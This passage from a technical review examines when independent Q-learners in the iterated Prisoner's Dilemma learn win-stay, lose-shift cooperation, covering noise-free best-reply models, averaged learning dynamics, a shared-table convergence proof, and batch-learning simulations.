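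Komatsu then ran 1,000 pairs of independent Q-learners from each of several sets of starting Q-values. When the exploration rate began at 1 and gradually declined, every pair learned always-cooperate, whatever its starting values. When it began at 0.02, the outcome depended on the starting values. Of the pairs whose Q-values all started at zero, 823 learned always-cooperate, 64 learned win-stay, lose-shift, and 13 learned lose-shift. Of the pairs whose starting values favoured win-stay, lose-shift, 999 kept it. Of those whose starting values favoured lose-shift, 993 kept it. These 993 pairs alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which gave each learner an average payoff of about 1.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

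## Learning without random noise: which starting values lead to cooperation

Starting values matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, but their effect is hard to see in ordinary runs because two pairs of learners with identical starting values can finish with different strategies by chance. Several researchers have therefore studied learning without randomness, so that the starting values determine the outcome. The share of starting values that lead to win-stay, lose-shift ranges from under 2 percent to about half, depending on how the learners update.

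### Best replies as a network

In the most abrupt kind of noise-free learning, both players simultaneously switch to the best reply to the other's current strategy. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One*, used computer algebra to map these switches as a network of arrows between the 256 strategy pairs. They also showed that batch Q-learning, in which players hold their strategies fixed while collecting experience and update only afterwards, follows the arrows if the batch is infinitely large. Barfuss and Meylahn extended the network to players that explore.

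The learning paths below use the payoffs T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2 and a gamma of 0.9, and exploration is too rare to change any best reply. Two players who start with tit-for-tat both switch to always-cooperate, which is the best reply to tit-for-tat. They then both switch to always-defect, which is the best reply to always-cooperate, and stay there.

Learners reach win-stay, lose-shift by starting from its opposite, the strategy that cooperates after the two players' moves differed and defects after they matched. A learner can exploit a partner with this strategy forever. If the partner is about to cooperate, the learner defects and gets 1.5, and because their moves differed, the partner cooperates again. If the partner is about to defect, the learner does best to cooperate once, which loses 0.2 but starts the exploitation. The best reply is therefore to cooperate after a match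 and defect after a mismatch, which is win-stay, lose-shift. But both learners switch to it at the same time, so neither still faces a partner it can exploit this way, and they cooperate.

No other starting pair leads both players to win-stay, lose-shift. A best reply depends only on the partner's next move, so win-stay, lose-shift can be the best reply only to a strategy that makes one move after the players' moves match and the other after they differ. The only such strategies are win-stay, lose-shift and its opposite. The opposite is not the best reply to any strategy, so each player must start with one of these two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 pairs out of 256, or 0.015625. Barfuss and Meylahn found the same figure as the maximum over all payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates in their model. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the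 iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, worked out the best reply to each of the sixteen strategies in a donation game with rare errors and no discounting. They also found that win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply only to itself and its opposite.

Many pairs never settle. If one player always defects and the other uses win-stay, lose-shift, each player's best reply is the strategy the other is using, so they keep swapping strategies indefinitely. With the payoffs above, 82 of the 256 pairs end in a cycle of this kind. At gamma = 0.2, every pair settles on always-defect within two steps.

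### Switching one at a time

The cycles arise because both players update their strategies at exactly the same time. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) presents an algorithm that avoids them and has a proof of convergence. Decentralized Q-learning is designed for players that cannot see each other's strategies. It divides play into long phases, during which each player keeps its strategy fixed apart from exploration. Each learner therefore has the stationary environment that ordinary Q-learning needs. At the end of a phase, a player whose strategy is no longer a best reply, according to its Q-values, either switches to one that is or, with some probability, keeps the old strategy for another phase. Eventually one player switches while the other keeps its strategy, which breaks the cycle.

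The proof covers weakly acyclic games, in which players can get from any pair of strategies to an equilibrium through a sequence of best replies, switching one at a time. Meylahn (2025), in *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria*, derived a test for this property. The test uses a graph with one node for each strategy and an arrow from each strategy to its best reply, which is smaller than the network of strategy pairs. Meylahn used it to prove that Decentralized Q-learning converges in three two-player, two-action games with one round of memory, and analysed the probability of reaching each equilibrium. Meylahn (2024) reported in *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning*, a conference talk on the same work, that the Prisoner's Dilemma is weakly acyclic. The work was motivated by antitrust policy. According to *Can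 Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024), none of the pricing algorithms that researchers had shown to collude had a convergence guarantee, so nobody could say in theory how likely collusion was.

For the payoffs used here, the arrows lead to always-defect from thirteen of the sixteen strategies and to win-stay, lose-shift from two. The remaining strategy, grim trigger, leads to itself. When one player switches alone, it adopts the best reply to the other player's strategy, and both players then follow the arrows from that strategy. The strategy of the player that stayed put therefore determines where the pair ends up. If the starting pair is random and each player is equally likely to be the first to switch alone, the pair has a 2 in 16 chance of ending up at win-stay, lose-shift.

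| Where the pair ends | Both switch at once | One eventually switches alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect | 66.0% | 81.25% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Grim trigger | 0.4% | 6.25% |
| Endless cycle | 32.0% | 0% |

Staggering the switches makes cooperation eight times as likely, though it also makes defection more likely. The calculation assumes the phases are long enough for each player to identify its best reply.

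### Moving only part of the way

Ordinary temporal-difference learners don't jump to a best reply, because alpha limits how far each update moves an estimate. Barfuss and Meylahn built a noise-free model of this slower process by replacing everything random in Expected SARSA with its average:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + alpha × [ expected reward + gamma × expected next value − Q(s, a) ]

The expected reward averages over what the partner might do. If the partner's current strategy is to cooperate and epsilon is 0.1, cooperating earns 1 with probability 0.95 and −0.2 with probability 0.05, so the model uses 0.94 every time. The expected next value is the discounted reward the learner would collect from the next state onwards if both players kept their current strategies and exploration rates. Because there are four states, the model finds these values at each step by solving four linear equations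 exactly. It then updates each player's eight Q-values, all at the same time.

This is easier for the learner than real Expected SARSA, where it relies on its own estimates of the next state's value, which may be wrong. In the model, the starting values determine only which action has the higher initial value in each state and by how much.

Barfuss and Meylahn started the model from 250 random sets of Q-values at each point on a grid of learning rates and exploration rates. They set gamma to 0.99 and used two sets of payoffs (T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and T = 1.25, S = −0.25). When alpha and epsilon were both below about 0.1, between 40 and 50 percent of the starts led to win-stay, lose-shift, and fewer than half led to always-defect. When either exceeded 0.1, more than half led to always-defect. This held for both sets of payoffs. With 250 starts, the sampling error on a share of 45 percent is about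 six percentage points either way, so differences within the 40–50 percent range could be due to chance.

Under the equilibrium conditions, grim trigger can persist at epsilon = 0.01 only if gamma is below about 0.986 on the first set of payoffs and 0.990 on the second. As predicted, the model with gamma at 0.99 reached grim trigger on the second set but not on the first.

A basin of 40 to 50 percent is about thirty times the size of the one in the best-reply network. Two learners with perfect information therefore reach cooperation from far more starting values if they use only part of that information at each update. A small example shows how this can happen, using the same payoffs as before, a gamma of 0.9 and no exploration.

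If both players start with identical tables that favour cooperation in every state, each faces a partner that always cooperates, and the target for defecting is 0.5 higher than the target for cooperating in every state. With alpha at 1, all four states switch to defection in the first update, and the pair is stuck in always-defect. With alpha at 0.1, a state switches only after the gap between its values for cooperating and defecting has closed, so the states with small gaps switch first. This changes the partner's behaviour and therefore the targets for the states that haven't switched yet.

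Suppose the value of cooperating starts 1 point above the value of defecting in CC and DD, but only 0.1 above it in CD and DC. After two updates, the leads in CD and DC are gone while those in CC and DD are still 0.715, so both players use win-stay, lose-shift. Defecting on a cooperative partner now brings a round of punishment, which puts the target for cooperating after CC 0.4 above the target for defecting. The remaining leads stop shrinking, and the pair has reached the cooperative equilibrium. If alpha were above two-thirds, the first update would have eliminated all four leads before the punishment was in place.

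| Lead of cooperation in CC, CD, DC, DD | Result with alpha = 0.1 | Result with alpha = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift after 2 updates | Always-defect |
| 0.1, 1, 1, 0.1 | Win-stay, lose-shift after 8 updates | Always-defect |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift after 3 updates | Always-defect |
| 1, 3, 0.1, 1 | Always-defect after 4 updates | Always-defect |

In all four rows, both players start with always-cooperate, so the starting strategies alone no longer determine the outcome. In the last row, the players are so strongly inclined to cooperate after CD that they keep cooperating after being exploited. This makes exploitation very profitable, and cooperation after CC collapses before the players learn to retaliate.

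Alpha may not account for all of the difference between 1.6 percent and 40–50 percent. An arrow in the network leads to the best of all sixteen strategies, whereas the averaged model calculates an action's value as if the learner will keep its present strategy afterwards. So even at alpha = 1, one update improves the strategy but may not reach the best reply. But the grid varied only alpha, and always-defect became more common as alpha rose.

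### Softmax exploration

Everything so far concerns epsilon-greedy learners, for which a lead of 0.01 produces the same behaviour as a lead of 10. Under softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, the size of the lead matters. With two actions, the rule is

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp( (Q for defecting − Q for cooperating) / temperature ))

A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a temperature near zero makes the learner almost always take the better action.

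Softmax makes cooperation harder to sustain under win-stay, lose-shift, because that strategy punishes defection only mildly. In the example above, the learned value of cooperating after CC settles only 0.4 above that of defecting. At temperature 1, that lead produces cooperation only 60 percent of the time, even against a partner that never makes a mistake. Reaching 98 percent requires lowering the temperature to 0.1. Against grim trigger the lead is 8.5, and cooperation after CC is almost certain at either temperature. A softmax learner therefore explores most where the incentive to cooperate is weakest. Barfuss and Meylahn left softmax for future work, so their 40–50 percent applies only to epsilon-greedy learners.

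Geng and colleagues used softmax in actor–critic learning, where a learner keeps one table of estimated values and another of preferences, and applies softmax to the preferences. A preference keeps growing as long as its action looks better than the learner's average, so even a lead of 0.4 ends in near-certain cooperation. They proved that an equilibrium is stable under the averaged version of this method if the prescribed action is strictly the best in every state, the same condition they derived for epsilon-greedy Q-learning. The proof assumes that the values adapt much faster than the preferences. It shows that learners starting close enough to the equilibrium will reach it, but it doesn't measure the full range of starting values that lead there.

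Without that separation of speeds, softmax learners can appear cooperative for a long time and then stop cooperating. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an alpha of 0.01, a gamma of 0.8 and a temperature of 1. In one run, the players began with 90 and 70 percent chances of cooperating and Q-values centred on zero. They soon appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation, but it broke down after about two million rounds. Their cooperation rates eventually fell into a permanent oscillation, rising and falling in turn.

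Cooperation lasted because the players almost never defected. While both cooperate, the estimate for cooperating is updated in nearly every round and approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The target for defecting is then 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so defection is better, but a learner corrects its estimate for defecting only when it defects. If that estimate is 10 points below the estimate for cooperating, the learner defects about once in 22,000 rounds, and each defection closes only one percent of the gap between the estimate and its target. A run stopped after a million rounds would have looked like stable cooperation. The long cooperative phase depended on the starting values and did not occur when Goll and colleagues centred them on 25, the highest value any action could have.

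### Uneven updates and missing noise

Earlier averaged models did not predict this behaviour. For the same game, they predict that both players will settle within a few hundred steps at about a 23 percent chance of cooperating, whatever the discount factor. Goll and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that learners update every Q-value at every step. Learners that update from very large batches do this, as does the averaged Expected SARSA model, but an ordinary learner updates only the Q-value of the action it has just taken.

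They corrected the model by multiplying each expected update by the probability of the action. The corrected model has the same resting point as the old one, but at temperature 1 that point is stable only when gamma is below about 0.75. Above that, the players oscillate if their starting values differ even slightly. When one player begins to cooperate more, the other's estimate for defecting rises quickly because it defects often, while its estimate for cooperating lags behind. By the time that estimate catches up, the first player's behavior has changed again.

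Geng and colleagues included uneven updating in their equations for epsilon-greedy learners with memory by weighting each Q-value by the chance that its state and action occur at least once in a batch. When both learners play win-stay, lose-shift at epsilon = 0.1, each cooperates after CC in about 78 percent of all rounds and after CD in about 0.24 percent. Learners that update after every round therefore update the Q-value for cooperating after CC more than 300 times as often as the one for cooperating after CD. With batches of 64 rounds, they update the first in practically every batch and the second in about one batch in seven. With batches of 4,096 rounds, a size Barfuss and Meylahn used in simulations, they update both in nearly every batch.

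In the epsilon-greedy case, these weights cannot destabilise a strict equilibrium. Small changes in the Q-values leave the greedy actions unchanged, so both players behave as before and the targets stay fixed. Under softmax, every small change in a value alters behaviour slightly, which is how the lag can reinforce itself. Uneven updating can still move the basin boundaries for epsilon-greedy learners, though. In the example of the four leads, the outcome depended on which state changed first, and a state that seldom occurs will change late. The 40–50 percent figure comes from a model in which all states change at the same pace, so it need not hold for learners that update after every round.

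The averaged models also leave out sampling noise. A real learner estimates from the particular rounds it plays, and a run of unlucky ones can skew its estimates. Geng and colleagues calculated that this noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves it, and that it is greatest for actions the learner rarely tries. Without noise, a pair that starts in the basin of always-defect can never leave. When Barfuss and Meylahn restored the noise, the share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose to more than 80 percent, so many of those pairs must have started outside that strategy's noise-free basin.

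## A convergence proof for learners that share one table of values

The averaged models replace each update with its expected value, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates after every round and keeps the randomness from exploration. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bertrand and colleagues presented a proof that two ordinary Q-learners that begin by defecting in every state learn to cooperate. The proof requires both players to use the same Q-table.

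### Optimistic starting values

After each round, the algorithm updates only the shared table's entry for the first player's state and action. Play begins in DD, with always-defect as the greedy strategy.

Learners that never explore can easily get stuck in such a position. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) contains a minimal example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0.1 and 1. Both estimates start at zero, and the learner picks at random only to break ties. In half of all runs, it tries the worse action first. That action's estimate then rises above zero, so the learner keeps choosing it and never tries the other.

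The usual remedy is to start with estimates that are too high. Each action the learner tries then returns less than estimated, so the learner lowers its estimate for that action and tries another. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes this as a popular way to encourage exploration and cites a proof that Q-learning reaches a near-optimal solution if the starting values are high enough. But very high values take a long time to correct.

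Bertrand and colleagues need milder optimism. Two estimates must lie above what defection eventually delivers but below the value of permanent mutual cooperation. In their experiments, a single number g sets the payoffs: T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. They mostly use g = 1.8, which gives T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, with gamma at 0.6. This game favours cooperation because a lone defection gains only 0.2, while the round of punishment loses 1.6. Without exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium at any gamma above 0.125.

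With these payoffs, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/0.4 = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9. Alternating between the two, starting with a round of mutual defection, is worth (P + gamma × R)/(1 − gamma²) = 6.5. The starting values must satisfy the following conditions.

| Starting value | Condition | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating after DD | Above 5 | Defecting after DD eventually looks worse than cooperating |
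| Cooperating after DD | Below 6.5 | The estimate rises when the players try cooperating |
| Cooperating after CC | Above 6.5 | Defecting after CC eventually looks worse than cooperating |
| Cooperating after CC | Below 9 | The estimate rises once the players cooperate repeatedly |
| Defecting after DD | Below the value of cooperating after CC | Cooperation keeps its lead after DD while the players alternate |

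### From defection to cooperation in three phases

Without exploration, these conditions guarantee that the pair learns win-stay, lose-shift. The run below uses alpha = 0.1 and starting values that meet all five conditions. The players prefer to defect after CD and DC, but they never reach those states without exploration.

| After round | Both players' move | Defect after DD | Cooperate after DD | Defect after CC | Cooperate after CC |
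| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 7.00 | 6.00 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 17 | Defect | 5.999 | 6.00 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 18 | Cooperate | 5.999 | 6.27 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 19 | Defect | 5.999 | 6.27 | 8.23 | 8.00 |
| 20 | Cooperate | 5.999 | 6.50 | 8.23 | 8.00 |
| 21 | Defect | 5.999 | 6.50 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 22 | Cooperate | 5.999 | 6.69 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 23 | Cooperate | 5.999 | 6.69 | 7.99 | 8.04 |

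In the first phase, both players defect in every round, and only the estimated value of defecting after DD changes. It starts at 7, and each update moves it 4 percent of the remaining distance to 5. After 17 rounds it falls below 6, the estimated value of cooperating, which has not been updated.

The players now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, which is the lose-shift strategy, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for an average payoff of 2.8. Cooperating after DD gains value because it yields 3.6 and leads to CC, which the players rate highly. Defecting after CC loses value because it yields only 2. If the alternation continued indefinitely, the value of defecting after CC would settle at 6.5, but in round 21 it drops below 8, the value of cooperating in that state.

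The strategy is now win-stay, lose-shift. The players cooperate once more to get from DD to CC, and then stay in CC. Each further round raises the value of cooperating after CC towards 9. The value of defecting after CC stays at 7.99, since neither player defects again.

Bertrand and colleagues show on their conference slides that a pair meeting none of the conditions kept defecting, and a pair meeting only the first switched back and forth between always-defect and lose-shift. In the paper, they make the stronger claim that the pair does not reach win-stay, lose-shift if any one condition fails.

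That is too strong. The conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary, as their own practical suggestion for choosing starting values shows. They propose first letting the learner play at random. With these payoffs, random play teaches it a value of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. This breaks the second condition, because the value of cooperating after DD is above 6.5. But two greedy players who start from these values with alpha at 0.1 defect for three rounds, alternate for six and then cooperate for good.

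### The theorem with exploration

Exploration complicates the argument because random moves update estimates that the three phases leave alone. It can also produce the outcomes CD and DC. The second theorem keeps the same starting conditions and also requires exploration to be rare enough for win-stay, lose-shift to remain an equilibrium. Let p be the acceptable probability of failure. In this report's convention for epsilon, Bertrand and colleagues require

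alpha ≤ C × log(2/epsilon) / log(1/p)

for some constant C. With probability at least 1 − p, the pair then reaches either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/alpha.

Win-stay, lose-shift is the only strategy mentioned in the slides and in the paper's discussion of the theorem. The formal statement is weaker, because it also holds for a pair that reaches lose-shift, where the players cooperate in only about half of the rounds. It also guarantees only that the pair reaches one of these strategies, not that it stays there.

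The proof compares a run that includes exploration with the greedy run described above. One update can change an estimate by at most alpha × (T − S)/(1 − gamma). If the players make k exploratory moves during a phase, each estimate that the greedy run does not update changes at most 2k times. When k is small enough, these changes cannot reverse the order of any two values that should keep their order, so the phase ends as it would without exploration. Halving alpha doubles the length of the phase but doubles the number of exploratory moves that the proof allows. The result therefore depends on the proportion of exploratory moves, which is unlikely to be much larger over a long phase than expected from epsilon.

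After the pair reaches lose-shift, further exploration can send it back to always-defect. Bertrand and colleagues argue that the pair can then return to lose-shift, possibly with a smaller gap between the values of defecting and cooperating after CC. They also mention that exploration might make cooperating the higher-valued action after CC while the pair still defects after DD. The pair would then be playing grim trigger, which the theorem does not list among its outcomes.

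The proof covers only extremely rare exploration. It bounds the probability of more than k exploratory moves in n rounds by 2^n × epsilon^(k+1). In the run above, the first phase lasts 17 rounds and the values after CC start only 0.5 apart, so the argument works only if no exploratory moves occur in that phase. At epsilon = 0.02, the bound on the probability of failure is about 2,600, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. The true probability of at least one exploratory move is about 29 percent. Epsilon would have to be below about 0.0000004 for the bound to fall to 5 percent. A more careful count would allow more exploration.

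The theorem states that the constant C does not depend on gamma, the payoffs or the starting values, but the number of exploratory moves that the proof allows depends on all three.

### What the experiments add

In simulations, the learners cooperated at exploration rates far above those the proof covers. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of alpha and epsilon, all with optimistic starting values. The share of runs that ended in cooperation was highest when alpha and epsilon were both low. In separate runs at epsilon = 0.02, the average path of the Q-values was almost the same as without exploration. They also ran simulations without exploration for values of g from 1.75 to 1.9, and the pair reached cooperation sooner when g was higher.

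No run by Bertrand and colleagues ended in cooperation when their epsilon was 0.2, which is 0.4 in this report's notation. They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being an equilibrium at that rate, but a formula in their appendix contradicts this. The formula gives the amount by which cooperating beats defecting after CC when both players use win-stay, lose-shift. With g = 1.8 and gamma = 0.6, that amount is 0.76 without exploration and about 0.12 at epsilon = 0.4. The equilibrium disappears only when epsilon reaches about 0.51.

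A likelier explanation, which they did not test, is that so much exploration makes the equilibrium hard to reach and easy to lose. While both players prefer to defect, cooperation is tried on one visit in five to DD, usually against a partner that defects. This reduces the optimism that the first phase depends on. Random cooperation by the partner also makes defecting more rewarding, so the value of always defecting settles at 5.9 instead of 5. Even a pair that reached win-stay, lose-shift would have trouble keeping it. With alpha at 0.1, a single random defection by the partner would lower the estimate for cooperating after CC by about 0.19, which is more than its lead over the estimate for defecting.

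Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network, here with 32 hidden units, replaces the table. The network first trained against a random opponent and then played against itself, while epsilon fell from 1 to 0.02. In the five runs they show, it started by defecting in every state and reached win-stay, lose-shift around iteration 6,000. Each iteration used a batch of rounds. The paper is inconsistent about the settings for this test, giving gamma as 0.6 in the text and 0.8 in the appendix, and the length of the initial training as either 500 or 600 iterations.

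The network learned the strategy differently from the players in the proof. It began cooperating after CD, then after DD, then after CC, and finally went back to defecting after CD. In the proof, the players never cooperate after CD. The test shows that self-play can lead a neural network to the same strategy, but it doesn't confirm that the three-phase mechanism is why this happens.

### The objection to a shared table

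Two greedy players that share one table and start in DD always make the same move. They therefore only ever receive R or P, so the pair is in effect a single learner choosing between payoffs of 3.6 and 2. T and S do not appear in the conditions on the starting values because neither player ever receives them.

The same argument also applies to games where win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium, such as the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two greedy players with a shared table would never discover that a lone defection is profitable, and suitable starting values would still lead them to permanent cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues exclude such games by assuming that the equilibrium exists, but their proof without exploration doesn't use that assumption. The assumption matters only when players explore and can find out what a lone defection earns.

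Players with separate tables can start cooperating at different times, even without exploration. Suppose each player has its own table with the starting values from the run above, except that the second player's value for defecting after DD is 7.5 instead of 7. Both players value defecting at 6 after CD and DC. Each table meets all the conditions. After 17 rounds, the first player prefers to cooperate, but the second still prefers to defect. The first player therefore receives 1.8 instead of 3.6, and its estimate for cooperating after DD falls from 6 to 5.94. The second player receives 3.8, which raises its estimate for defecting from 6.25 to 6.36 and delays its switch. Over the next eight rounds, the first player tries cooperating twice more, alone both times, and its estimate for cooperating falls to 5.83. The two players might still cooperate in the same round later, but the proof no longer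 guarantees it.

Bertrand and colleagues say the major limitation of their analysis is that both theorems depend on self-play. In reply to the objection, they cite the simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, in which learners with separate tables moved between strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. They argue that a proof for separate tables would have to determine how much time the learners spend playing each strategy in the long run. They leave that problem open, along with extensions to other learning algorithms and to pricing games.

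Later theory has filled only part of the gap. The stability proof by Geng and colleagues applies to learners with separate tables, but only once they are close to win-stay, lose-shift. In their simulations, learners that started in always-defect also escaped it and learned win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise.

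## Simulations: how often two separate learners end up cooperating

The proofs don't cover the ordinary case, in which two learners keep separate tables, start far from cooperation and update after every round. The evidence for that case comes from simulations, and the early ones gave conflicting results. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, set out to explain why Q-learners had cooperated in some experiments and not in others.

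### Early results

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play against tit-for-tat and against each other. The learners differed in how many past rounds they could see, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network. According to Tillett's *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they explored by softmax with a falling temperature. Every learner found the best reply to tit-for-tat. Learning against another learner was much harder, and the learners that did best used tables, saw more past rounds and explored for longer.

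According to *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010), Sandholm and Crites used a scaled-down version of the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and reported mutual cooperation in half of the final rounds after 62.5 million rounds of play. That figure could mean that half of the pairs always cooperated or that every pair cooperated half the time.

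Vassiliades and Christodoulou got less cooperation from the same payoffs. Their epsilon-greedy learners, with epsilon at 0.1, did not learn to cooperate in 30 runs of 60,000 rounds. They also tried softmax learners that saw the previous round, with alpha and gamma both at 0.9 and a temperature that fell from 11 towards 1. After 1,000 rounds, both players were cooperating about 12 percent of the time.

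Masuda and Ohtsuki (2009) found in *A Theoretical Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that learners with only two states cooperate with retaliating opponents and defect against opponents that always cooperate or always defect. Two learners with four states each could establish mutual cooperation if the learning rate was small enough.

A well-known negative result came from a different kind of learner. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a baseline of independent policy-gradient learners, which adjust their probabilities of cooperating directly instead of comparing Q-values. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, they averaged close to −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. The paper's own method, in which each learner takes account of how its behaviour will change the other's next update,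 produced far more cooperation.

### A thousand pairs

Barfuss and Meylahn ran 1,000 pairs of Expected SARSA learners from random starting values. The payoffs were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, with gamma at 0.98, epsilon at 0.01 and alpha at 0.1. Each learner updated after every round. By the end, both players cooperated almost all the time. Because of random moves, even a pair using win-stay, lose-shift at epsilon = 0.01 cooperates in only about 98 percent of rounds.

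Learning took on the order of a million rounds. The shared-table learners described above needed 23 rounds, but they had favourable starting values and always moved together. Two separate learners that both prefer to defect cooperate with each other only when both explore in the same round. At epsilon = 0.01 this happens about 25 times in a million rounds, so they have few chances to learn what mutual cooperation is worth.

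The result shows that separate learners can cooperate without special mechanisms, but not why they do. In the noise-free model, at most 40 to 50 percent of starting values led to win-stay, lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn suspected that the difference came from chance variation in the rounds a learner plays, so they built an algorithm that let them increase or decrease this variation.

### Learning in batches

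The algorithm gives each learner two tables of Q-values, one for acting and one for estimating. It repeats three steps.

1. The two learners play K rounds. Their acting tables stay fixed, so each faces an opponent whose strategy does not change.
2. Each learner uses the record of those rounds to revise its estimating table. The first sample for an entry counts in full, the next has a weight of one half, then one third, and so on, so that all the samples in a batch count equally.
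3. Each learner moves its acting table towards the new estimates, by a fraction alpha of the gap.

With K = 1 this is the ordinary online learner. As K grows, chance averages out, and an infinite K gives the noise-free model.

Barfuss and Meylahn ran 1,000 pairs of learners with a batch size K of 4,096 and another 1,000 with K = 2,048, all with epsilon = 0.1, gamma = 0.99 and alpha = 0.3. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift climbed steadily to over 80 percent, about twice the noise-free maximum. It reached high levels after on the order of 100,000 rounds, about a tenth as many as in the online run. With K = 4,096, 100,000 rounds is about 24 batches, so each learner had revised its strategy very few times.

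The two experiments also differed in epsilon, alpha and gamma, so the tenfold gain in speed does not isolate the effect of batches. The higher exploration rate alone makes accidental mutual cooperation between two defectors a hundred times as frequent.

The noise-free model is a closer comparison, but it differs from a batch learner in more than noise. A batch learner also has to estimate the next-state values that the model calculates exactly, and it gets no new evidence about an action it did not try. The doubling of cooperation therefore reflects the combined effect of sampling noise, errors in the next-state values and uneven updating.

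### Why chance might favour cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesise that noise dislodges learners from always-defect and grim trigger more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Their evidence is that the shares of pairs using always-defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share using win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. If 80 percent of pairs use win-stay, lose-shift and that share is steady, a pair not using it must be four times as likely to switch to it as a pair using it is to switch away. If the share is still rising, the ratio is higher than four.

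At epsilon = 0.1 and gamma = 0.99, grim trigger is not an equilibrium on either of the two sets of payoffs that Barfuss and Meylahn studied. Even learners with perfect information would abandon it, so noise isn't needed to explain the decline.

Always-defect is an equilibrium at any setting, so learners can escape it only by chance. A calculation from the algorithm's rules suggests how this could happen, but this is an inference because Barfuss and Meylahn did not trace individual escapes.

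Two players using always-defect are in state CC only about ten times in a batch of 4,096 rounds, so each tries cooperating there about once every two batches. If both try it in the same round, each receives 1, whereas cooperating against a defector that explores at this rate earns −0.14 on average. That reward is usually the batch's only sample for cooperating in CC, so with alpha at 0.3 it raises the estimate by about 0.34. Defecting was ahead by only 0.215, so both players now prefer to cooperate in CC, which makes their strategy grim trigger.

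This should happen about once in 160,000 rounds, which roughly matches the time scale of the simulation. Grim trigger is not an equilibrium at these settings, so both players then have reason to start cooperating after DD. If they change their behaviour in DD before they change it in CD and DC, they reach win-stay, lose-shift.

Returning from win-stay, lose-shift to always-defect would take a much less likely run of luck than the single lucky round that can end always-defect. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift visit every state often. Even their rarest moves, cooperating after CD or DC, occur about ten times each per batch, and in those states the value of defecting is higher by about 1. The gap is smallest after CC and DD, where the value of cooperating is higher by 0.317. Each player tries defecting after DD about 18 times per batch, which is enough to keep the sampling error from payoffs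 and next states to a few hundredths, provided that the values of those next states are accurate.

If noise drives cooperation, very large batches should lower the share of cooperative pairs towards the noise-free level. Barfuss and Meylahn varied the batch size K from 1,000 to 10,000 and found no consistent pattern. But noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so this tenfold increase reduces it by a factor of about three. A test with much larger batches would be more informative.

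### How much to explore and how fast to learn

The same runs show how much the result depends on the settings. Barfuss and Meylahn combined ten batch sizes with five learning rates and five exploration rates, with gamma at 0.99. For each combination, they recorded the share of 1,000 pairs using win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds, and how long that share took to reach 40 percent. The final share was close to 100 percent in a large proportion of the combinations.

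An exploration rate of 0.3 was too high and led to little cooperation. At that rate, win-stay, lose-shift only narrowly satisfies the equilibrium conditions. The table shows the preferred action's lead over the alternative under Expected SARSA, with T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and gamma = 0.99.

| Epsilon | Win-stay, lose-shift: lead of cooperating after CC or DD | Always-defect: lead of defecting in any state |
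| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.215 |
| 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.230 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.245 |

At an exploration rate of 0.3, the incentive to cooperate has almost vanished, and small errors can reverse it. But the leads don't explain everything. In the middle row, at 0.2, the lead is larger under always-defect, yet Barfuss and Meylahn still found high cooperation with suitable batch sizes, so how often the players sample each state must matter as well. With their other payoffs, T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, cooperating would still lead by 0.235 at an exploration rate of 0.3, so a weak incentive explains less there.

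With very low exploration, learners still reached cooperation, but slowly. (The paper prints the low setting as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.) Two players using always-defect both cooperate through exploration in about 5,000 of two million rounds at epsilon = 0.1, but in only four or five at 0.003.

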